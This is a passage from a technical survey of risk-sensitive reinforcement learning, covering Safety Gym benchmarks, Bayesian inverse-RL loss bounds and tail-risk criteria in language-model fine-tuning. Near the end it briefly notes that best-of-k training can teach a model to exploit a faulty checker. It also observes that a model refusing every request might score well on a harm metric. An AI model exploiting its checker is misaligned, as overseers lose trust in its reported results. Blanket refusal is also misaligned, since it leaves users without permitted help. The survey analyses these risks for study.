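On HalfCheetah, both tail-aware methods eliminated a very high tail cost but lost 12% to 15% of the return. On Hopper, OQ-SAC did the same but lost 25% of the return, while WCSAC increased the tail cost. On Ant, the ordinary method was already safe, and WCSAC kept its tail cost low only because it failed at the task. The test was somewhat unfair to WCSAC, because Tetteh and Fleming gave it the normal approximation and a fixed multiplier of 5 instead of the original's adjustable one.

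It is also unclear how much of OQ-SAC's success comes from penalising the tail of the cost distribution. When Tetteh and Fleming made the critic penalise the mean cost instead, OQ-SAC remained safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose to 1246. A robot can avoid all cost in these tasks by staying below the speed limit, so a strong enough penalty on the mean also removes the tail.

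None of the methods controlled the tail of the cost distribution in navigation. Across four tasks, OQ-SAC had CVaRs of 204 to 468 and returns of at most 4.6. Tetteh and Fleming also examined 38 training runs with stricter or tail-aware constraints, including a quantile critic and a version that adds the remaining cost budget to the state. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130.

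One suggested explanation is that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task. That could explain a trade-off between return and safety, but it wouldn't explain a policy that achieves neither. If a robot starts outside the fixed circles and stands still, it incurs no cost from them. The results are therefore evidence that these algorithms failed to learn, not that no safe policy exists.

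Results were similar when the number of hazards changed. With one hazard, OQ-SAC had a CVaR of 40.9, already above the limit. With two, 94% of runs stayed within the limit, but the cost of the other 6% was so high that the CVaR was 116.2. With eight, the CVaR was 176.9, and the return was still about 27. Each figure comes from a single training run, and each CVaR from only the ten worst runs, so small differences mean little.

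Other researchers have also found strong risk aversion unhelpful. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) ran WCSAC on Safety Gym at α = 0.9, an almost risk-neutral setting, because it gave the best reward and cost.

### Unstable multipliers and harm during training

A Lagrange multiplier tends to overshoot because it adds up past violations. Suppose a multiplier of 1 would keep the cost steady, and each update lowers the cost by 5 for every unit the multiplier is above 1. The multiplier rises by 0.1 for each unit of cost above the limit of 25. If the multiplier starts at 1 and the cost at 35, the cost drops below 25 at the second update, when the multiplier has reached 2.5. Because the multiplier is still above 1, the cost keeps falling, to 14.4 by the fourth update. The multiplier then falls to 0, and by the seventh update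 the cost is above 25 again.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that inaccurate cost estimates make this worse. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering. Their PID Lagrangian methods also account for the size of the current violation and how quickly the cost is changing, so the Lagrange multiplier can start to fall before the cost has come down to the limit. They report much better stability on Safety Gym.

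Tetteh and Fleming instead fixed the multiplier for each task, at values from 0.06 to 30. In a single run on Ant, an adjustable multiplier had led to a return of 2715 during training but −628 for the final policy. With a fixed multiplier, the designer must again find the right penalty by trial and error, which constrained MDPs were meant to avoid.

Even a stable method can do a lot of harm before it has learned. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training run meets the limit of 25, but over the ten million steps for which Point trains in Safety Gym, it amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues concede that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They expect algorithms that discard old experience to remain limited, because such algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

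Researchers have often neglected this part of the benchmark. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Tetteh and Fleming's main comparisons also use only these two measures.

### Simulated hazards and real ones

Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, but not as exact simulations of them. The dangerous circles have no physical effect, so a robot that drives through one incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside but isn't damaged. Touching a moving object has the same cost per step as pressing the wrong button. The robot's simulated sensors also report each kind of object separately, so it doesn't have to learn to distinguish a vase from a goal.

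A real robot may be destroyed by its first mistake, and its designer may not know every hazard in advance. The limit of 25 also has no physical meaning, and it would be unacceptable if it counted steps in contact with a pedestrian. A good score is therefore evidence that an algorithm can trade reward against a stated cost, but weak evidence that a machine running it would be safe. A bad score is more informative, because an algorithm that cannot keep a simple robot out of clearly marked circles is unlikely to cope with hazards that are harder to recognise.

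Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) try to narrow the gap with *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark that compares reinforcement learning with conventional control methods. It adds disturbances to the robot's controls, measurements and physical properties, such as mass. The disturbances test whether a policy tolerates the kinds of error that the designer thought to include.

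## Risk when the reward or the model is uncertain

Every robot in Safety Gym learns from a cost function that a designer wrote. When nobody can write one, a robot can try to infer what a person wants from demonstrations. Several aims usually explain the same demonstrations, so a policy may be good for one aim and bad for another. The risk measures from earlier sections still apply, but to a distribution over possible aims instead of over the random outcomes of a policy.

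### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. The problem has no unique answer. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each possible reward function R a probability. It starts from a prior and raises the probability of reward functions that make the demonstrated actions likely. For this it needs a model of the demonstrator, usually the softmax rule:

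P(a | s, R) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q(s, b))

Here the sum runs over all available actions b, and Q(s, a) is the expected return under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter c represents trust in the demonstrator, who acts at random when c = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as c grows.

Suppose a technician maintains the machine from the earlier examples for a new owner. A service costs 8 and prevents a breakdown, which otherwise happens with probability 0.1. The technician doesn't know what a breakdown costs this owner, and considers 50, 100 and 200 equally likely. Skipping the service would then cost 5, 10 or 20 on average. The technician sees the owner buy the service once. With c = 0.5, the softmax rule gives that purchase a probability of 0.18, 0.73 or nearly 1. Dividing each of these by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.10, 0.38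 and 0.52.

### The 961st loss

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses this posterior to bound how much a policy might lose because the robot has misunderstood the demonstrator. Its α is the quantile level, so an α of 0.95 in the paper corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.05 here.

1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior.
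2. For each one, calculate the expected return of the best policy and subtract that of the policy under evaluation. The difference is the policy loss.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest, where k is N(1 − α) + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − 0.5, rounded up. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.05, k is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, or 961 after rounding up. The 950th loss would be a simple estimate of the value-at-risk (VaR), but it would be too low about half the time. If the samples are independent, the number of them below the true VaR has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9, so moving up 11 places gives a margin for bad luck in the sampling. (An exact count puts the confidence at about 94%, and the 962nd loss is the first to reach 95%.)

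The 95% confidence concerns only the sampling, and more samples make the margin relatively smaller. The 5% tail fraction is the posterior probability that the true loss exceeds the VaR, so it stays the same however many samples the robot draws.

If the technician always buys the service, the loss is 3 when a breakdown costs 50 and zero otherwise. About 95 of 1,000 samples then have a loss of 3, so the 961st loss is 3. If the technician always skips the service, the losses are 0, 2 and 12, and the 961st is 12, so buying has the lower bound. The price of 8 fixes the scale of these losses, whereas Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1.

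However, their samples are not independent, because Markov chain Monte Carlo generates them by moving in small steps from one reward function to a similar one, spending more time at likely functions. In the grid-world tests, they ran the chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample from the rest, which leaves about 495. Keeping only every 20th sample weakens the correlation but may not remove it. If 1,000 correlated samples were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the bound would have to be roughly the 986th loss. No choice of k helps if the chain never reaches an important group of reward functions. The method is also slow, because each step requires solving a planning problem.

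### Tighter bounds and a better ranking

Brown and Niekum compare their bound with one based on feature counts. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as types of terrain. The feature-count bound is the largest difference between any feature's discounted total in the demonstration and its discounted total under the policy. This is the loss under the worst weights, even if those weights are implausible.

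They tested both bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain and error-free demonstrations. The feature-count bound was never below the true loss. The VaR bounds were rarely below it and were much tighter after only a few demonstrations.

The VaR bound at α = 0.05 was also much tighter than an earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, compared with 142.6 and 47.5 for the earlier bound, and it was correct in 98% of grids. The earlier bound is a weak baseline here, though. The rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10, and even a bound of 47.5 provides no information.

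The driving test better illustrates why likelihood matters. The robot was given one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver avoided collisions, stayed on the road and otherwise changed lanes at random. Brown and Niekum then bounded the loss of three policies, averaging over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
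| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the right lane more than the demonstrator did. The VaR bound accounts for what the demonstrator did when another car was in the way, and it ranks all three policies correctly. But the gap between the safe policy and the one that ignores other cars is small, and the averages don't show how often a single repetition would have ranked them correctly.

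A robot can also use the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid, Brown and Niekum started from the policy that was best under the most likely reward function. They repeatedly made the single-state change of action that reduced the VaR most, until no change helped. The demonstration had shown that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The final policy avoided red cells, which the starting policy had crossed.

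### Asking for the right demonstration

If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. A person who places a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or next to a cup, and may not realise which further example would show the robot which one they mean. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose the example. With their method, ActiveVaR, the robot calculates the VaR of the policy loss from each possible starting state and asks what to do in the state where it is highest. It then updates the posterior and repeats the process until the highest VaR is below a threshold.

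An older method asks about the state where the robot is least sure which action is best, which can waste questions. In one example grid, every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue cell, so learning more about blue cells would not help the robot there. After one question on that side, the older method asked another next to a blue cell, while ActiveVaR asked about a yellow cell. On random 8 × 8 grids, ActiveVaR reduced the average loss quickly.

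In a second version, the robot shows a short run and the person marks the good and bad parts. ARC, which looks for the most informative run, learned more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. Choosing questions at random worked nearly as well as ActiveVaR on grids where almost any question was informative. In a grid with few informative states, random choice needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

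Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to place a vase and a spoon, using simulated demonstrations. The VaR at α = 0.05 stayed above the actual worst placement error and fell as the robot received more demonstrations. This supports using this bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations.

They suggest expressing the threshold as a percentage, by dividing the loss by the best achievable return. This works only if returns are positive, and the technician's are all negative. If the best return is −8 and the policy earns −10, the formula gives −25%, which is below any positive threshold, so the robot would stop asking too early.

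### Policies that hedge between explanations

Finding the policy with the best VaR over reward functions is NP-hard. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use CVaR. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of return)

where both terms are taken over the sampled reward functions. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the tail.

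The calculation is a linear program whose main variables are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. For each sampled reward function, the expected return is a weighted sum of these variables, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula expresses the CVaR of these returns with one more variable and linear constraints. Only the expected return under each reward function matters, so the agent doesn't need to track the reward it has collected so far, unlike when CVaR applied to the randomness within a run. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop.

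The designer must also choose whether to measure the policy's return alone or relative to the demonstrator's. Suppose a robot can take a short route through one white and one red cell, or a long route through five white cells. The demonstrator, starting elsewhere, crossed four white cells. Two explanations are equally likely, so at α = 0.05 the CVaR is the worse of the two costs.

| Explanation | Short route | Long route | Demonstrator |
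|---|---|---|---|
| White costs 1, red costs 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| White costs 3, red costs 5 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

The short route is better on its own cost, with a worst case of 11 compared with 15 for the long route. The long route is better relative to the demonstrator, because it costs at most 3 more than the demonstrator, while the short route can cost up to 7 more. Brown and colleagues found the same difference in a grid with one ambiguous demonstration. The policy chosen for its own return took a shortcut through a red cell, while the policy chosen for its return relative to the demonstrator avoided red at low λ.

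Choosing the route at random can do better still. If the robot takes the short route in 10 of every 13 runs, its expected cost is 9.6 under either explanation. But no single run costs 9.6; under the second explanation, for example, each run costs 8 or 15. The random policy therefore hedges against misunderstanding the demonstrator only if the average cost over many runs is what matters.

In a machine-replacement problem with 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced any parts. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the CVaR for a small loss in the mean. In the ambiguous grid, BROIL beat both a worst-case and a risk-neutral method on mean and CVaR. This mainly confirms that the linear program works, since BROIL optimises exactly these quantities over the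 same posterior.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown transitions. After each batch of runs, the agent scores every run under every sampled reward function, finds the functions under which the policy does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next update. Every run provides information about every reward function, so the agent needs no extra runs, whereas learning from rare bad runs was slow because few runs fell in the tail.

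These experiments test policies against a true reward that the agent doesn't know. In one, a robot had to collect rubbish while avoiding a grey border, and learned from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. It collected 8.4 pieces per run, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods, and spent less time on the border than any of them. In an arm-reaching task, no demonstration had entered a region that later lay in the way. The average reward function gave this region a positive value, so a risk-neutral agent spent 13.5 steps per run there. The cautious agent spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more steps at the target, 102.0 compared with 94.5.

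The results are promising, but Javed and colleagues report performance at the best λ for the rubbish task and for a boxing game. A robot that doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ that way. They also found that learning can become unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

### Which measures allow step-by-step planning

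Uncertainty about transition probabilities is harder to handle than uncertainty about rewards. The same policy visits different states under different models, so the linear program above no longer applies. The alternative is ordinary dynamic programming with a risk measure applied at each step to the uncertainty about the model, but Benyamine and colleagues prove that this works for very few risk measures.

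Whether it works depends on whether the model is static or resampled. A static model is drawn only once, like a batch of machines that is either defective or not, while a resampled model is drawn again at every step. The theorem covers measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome and never rate one outcome below another if it is at least as good in every case. It requires Bellman equations to hold for every problem in a broad class, in which the uncertainty about different states is independent.

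| Measure over models | Static model | Resampled model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | No | Yes |
| VaR, CVaR, entropic risk | No | No |

Even the mean return can fail to satisfy a Bellman equation when the model is static, meaning that its unknown parameters stay fixed over time. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.5. For a given X, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − X/2), and its mean over X is 1.386. A Bellman equation that uses the average X of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.347 instead of 1.386. The values differ because X is probably high if the process has survived several steps, but the equation still uses 0.5. If X is redrawn at every step, survival gives no information about future values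 of X, and the equation correctly gives 1.333.

CVaR fails because the proof requires the risk of a sum of independent quantities to equal the sum of their risks. Two independent machines under plan B had a combined CVaR of 53.3, but their separate CVaRs added up to 66.7. Entropic risk fails because each step of dynamic programming multiplies the next state's value by an uncertain probability, so scaling a quantity must scale its risk by the same factor. Entropic risk lacks this property, which is why switching from euros to cents changed the decisions based on it. Even an equal mix of the mean and the worst case fails.

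The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of planning with CVaR over models. Benyamine and colleagues mention adding variables to the state, using nested measures, and improving a policy directly with gradient methods. Rigter takes the first approach and includes the agent's current beliefs about the model in the state. The agent can then learn during a run, and a single CVaR covers both its uncertainty about the model and the randomness within the run.

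### When the posterior is wrong

All of these methods rely on a distribution over rewards or models, so they cannot protect against possibilities that the distribution rules out. If a breakdown actually costs the technician's owner 1,000, skipping the service has a loss of 92, but the bound for skipping is 12 because the prior gave no probability to costs above 200.

A missing feature has the same effect. In the driving test, the robot can tell whether it is tailgating, but the reward features describe only lanes and collisions, so no sampled reward function can penalise tailgating itself. A policy that follows other cars too closely without hitting them could therefore have a low bound. The arm in the reaching task avoided the unfamiliar region only because the designers had made that region a feature.

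The model of the demonstrator can also be wrong. Suppose a breakdown costs 50 and the owner bought the service by mistake. At c = 0.5, the bound for always buying is 3, which is the true loss. At c = 2, the technician trusts the purchase so much that the probability of a cost of 50 falls to about 0.001. The bound is then 0, and more samples would only make the technician more confident in that bound.

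In Brown and Niekum's tests, when the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, bounds calculated with c = 50 were often below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. They leave the choice of c for a particular person to future work. Until then, a designer could calculate the bound for several values of c and use the highest bound.

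People also make systematic mistakes that no value of c describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of mistake and compared a robot that knew which kind the person made with one that assumed the softmax rule. Wrongly assuming the softmax rule did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. The robot that assumes the softmax rule concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

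Theoretical results conflict on how much a small error in the demonstrator model matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also object that the proof uses the numerical distance between reward functions, because two functions that are very close can rank policies in opposite orders. Using a distance based on these rankings, they conclude that very mild model errors can cause very large reward errors.

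The softmax rule is still a better choice than assuming a perfect demonstrator. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference assuming a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification, while inference using the softmax rule is robust to many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong value of c is one of these kinds. If the person follows the softmax rule, their behaviour depends only on c times the return. A wrong c therefore only rescales the inferred reward, which still ranks all policies correctly.

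That result doesn't justify the bound at c = 50. A person who acts at random 20% of the time makes large mistakes as often as small ones, which the softmax rule doesn't allow. Brown and Niekum also fix the scale of the reward, so a wrong c distorts the weights instead. The bound also depends on the size of the losses, so ranking the policies correctly isn't enough.

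## Risk criteria in the fine-tuning of language models

No one can write a complete reward function for answering questions well, so developers of language models often learn one from people's judgements, much as the robots in the previous section learned one from demonstrations. A model trained on such a reward can give good answers on average but occasionally produce a dangerous one. Several research groups have therefore added a limit on harm or a tail criterion to the training.

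### Writing text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward arrives only when the text is complete. Each action fully determines the next state, so the only randomness comes from the prompt and the model's random choice of tokens.

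For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can supply the reward by checking the answer or running tests. For most other tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. They train the model on examples of good responses. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices. It assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))), which is the softmax rule with two options.
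3. Reinforcement learning raises the average of the score

r(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The second term averages to κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so it discourages the model from drifting far from the reference. (Papers usually write β for κ.)

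### Safe RLHF and its limit on average harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. Annotators agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

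The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings and labels train a cost model C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the model the ranking. The other two place the boundary between safe and harmful at zero. A cost of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of σ(2), or 88%, that the response is harmful.

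Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the expected cost instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. From the second round, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added those prompts to the training data.

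Three rounds of fine-tuning reduced the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that annotators labelled harmful on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the responses more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the multiplier.

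The limit on the mean cost is weaker in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative. In Safe RLHF, a very safe response has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful one. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −6 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the mean is −3.4, which meets the limit of −3, although the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20. If the nine had a cost of −12, the tenth could have a cost of 70 and the mean would still meet the limit. The low share of harmful responses, 2.45%, suggests that such offsetting was not common in the tests, but it does not measure how harmful those responses were.

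*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the final model meets the cost limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, guarantees this with high probability. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so it protects against an unlucky sample of test responses but not against a heavy tail of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

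### Training on the worst-scoring outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues use a single reward model and train on the responses with the lowest scores. Their method, RA-RLHF, adapts the relaxed α of Greenberg and colleagues so that early training still includes the model's successes. With a batch of 128 and α = 0.4, it uses all 128 responses for the first 30 updates. It then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until only the lowest 52 remain, 95% of the way through training.

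In the experiments, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) were given the opening of a text to continue. The continuations had to be positive for film reviews and free of toxic language for comments from Wikipedia or other websites. The table shows scores from the same automatic classifiers that provided the training reward. Higher scores are better, and a dash marks a mean that the comparison does not include.

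| Task and model | Tail, RLHF | Tail, RA-RLHF | Mean, RLHF | Mean, RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.44 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

The gain on Wikipedia comments is much larger than the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews with GPT-2 is less certain, because the standard deviations over three runs were 0.37 and 0.51. The two rows with means come from single runs. RA-RLHF also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 compared with 44.3.

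"Tail" in this table means the average over the most negative or toxic prompts, not over the worst responses, so a terrible response to a harmless prompt would not count. The results therefore show that RA-RLHF handles difficult prompts better, but they do not measure the CVaR of the model's responses.

The training step has a similar bias towards difficult prompts. It treats the selected responses as an ordinary batch and does not subtract the value-at-risk from each score, although Tamar and colleagues showed that this subtraction is essential for the gradient of CVaR. If the prompt largely determines which responses score worst, RA-RLHF is close to ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts.

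### When a tail criterion changes the best model

It may seem odd that RA-RLHF improved the mean as well as the tail, since risk aversion usually lowers the mean. The explanation probably lies in the RLHF score itself. Among all possible policies, the one with the highest average score is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / N(x)

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the score gives κ log N(x) for every response to the prompt.

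Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and κ = 1. The best policy gives the better response with probability 0.731. That response scores 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62, and the other scores 0 − log(0.269/0.5), which is also 0.62. The worst 5% of responses therefore have the same average score as all responses. No other policy can have a higher average over its worst 5%, because that average cannot exceed the policy's mean score, which cannot exceed 0.62.

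With a perfectly flexible model and complete training, the risk-neutral solution is thus also the best one for every α, whether the tail covers the responses to one prompt or to all prompts together. A tail criterion applied to this score can help only because real models share their parameters between prompts and training stops early. It then directs more of the training towards the responses that are still bad. That can be worth doing, but it does not express a preference for safety over average quality.

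In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model with an adjustable α, so that α can be set lower for a medical service than for a creative-writing tool. They apply the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to the RLHF score. One small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and α, and another mixes five sets of extra parameters according to α. These additions make the model about 1% larger.

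The table compares this model with models trained by RA-RLHF for one α. All start from Pythia-70M, a very small model. The harm score is the negative of a learned cost, and the sentiment score is the probability that a film review is positive. Each figure is the CVaR of the score at the α shown.

| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
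| Trained for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model did well at values of α that it had not seen in training. However, the model trained for α = 0.1 was almost as good on harm at α = 0.8, so there was little reason to adjust α. The sentiment scores suggest a trade-off, but they varied a lot between training runs. The harm scores also do not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request might score well.

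Liu and colleagues calculate the CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, which can hide harm that a few prompts cause. Suppose one prompt in 20 always produces a response with a cost of 20, and all other responses cost 0. The CVaR at α = 0.05 over all responses is 20. The per-prompt CVaR is 20 for one prompt and 0 for the other 19, so its average is 1, the same as the mean cost.

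### Limiting the tail of a separate cost

A limit on the tail of a separate cost can change the best policy even for a perfectly flexible model, because the reward no longer compensates for the cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the expected-cost limit of Safe RLHF with a comparison of whole distributions. Their method, RAD, compares the quantiles of the new model's cost with those of the reference model:

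∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ 10

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile level q and w(q) is a weight. Equal weights cover the whole distribution. For CVaR, w(q) is 1/α on the worst α share and 0 elsewhere.

The formula counts quantiles that improve but ignores those that get worse. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, while 90% of the new model's responses have a cost of −20 and 10% have a cost of 100. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new model passes despite its high-cost tail. An expected-cost limit of −10 would reject it, because its mean cost is −8. The CVaR version at α = 0.1 also rejects it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the ignored part to be zero, and report that it typically approaches zero by the end of training.

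Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. As one would expect, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost. It was also less helpful. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses, but the versions with equal weights and with value-at-risk weights averaged 92% and 88%, both below Safe RLHF.

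Nested risk has a different purpose in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. They build on direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It minimises −log σ(u), where

u = κ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − κ log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))

and y₁ is the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues subtract a term δ from u. To calculate δ, they apply a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk at every token to the log-ratio between the reference model and the new one, add up the results for each response, and take the difference. They report a better balance between following preferences and staying close to the reference model on three datasets. The risk here is drift from the reference model, so the method does not protect users from harm that the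 reference model already causes.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

In mathematics and programming, a wrong attempt may waste only computing time, so a developer can prefer a model that occasionally finds an excellent solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that such solutions are hard to find because the model must discover rare, coherent chains of many steps before it can learn much from them.

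A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.4. With one attempt per problem, the first model has the higher average success rate, 0.5 compared with 0.4. With eight attempts per problem, the first still averages 0.5, but the second averages 0.98.

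Another risk-seeking objective is (1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)]. This is the entropic formula with rewards in place of costs, so a positive β now gives extra weight to the best outcomes. The table shows how much each objective rises per unit increase in p when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
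| Exponential, β = 2 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CVaR is useless for exploration because the worst 5% of attempts are all wrong until the model's success rate exceeds 95%. Both risk-seeking objectives favour problems that the model almost never solves, but pass@8 barely rewards improvement on problems that it usually solves. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this argument in favour of its own risk-seeking method, which keeps learning from problems with high success rates. It also argues that pre-trained models begin with a narrow range of likely answers, and that risk-seeking training helps them move beyond it.

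Rewarding only the best attempt makes sense if the other attempts do no harm and the checker is reliable. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight bad solutions is 15%. Training on the best attempt can then teach the model to exploit the checker. If attempts can delete files or send messages, the effects of the seven unrewarded attempts may matter more than the result of the best one.

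### Low measured cost and low harm

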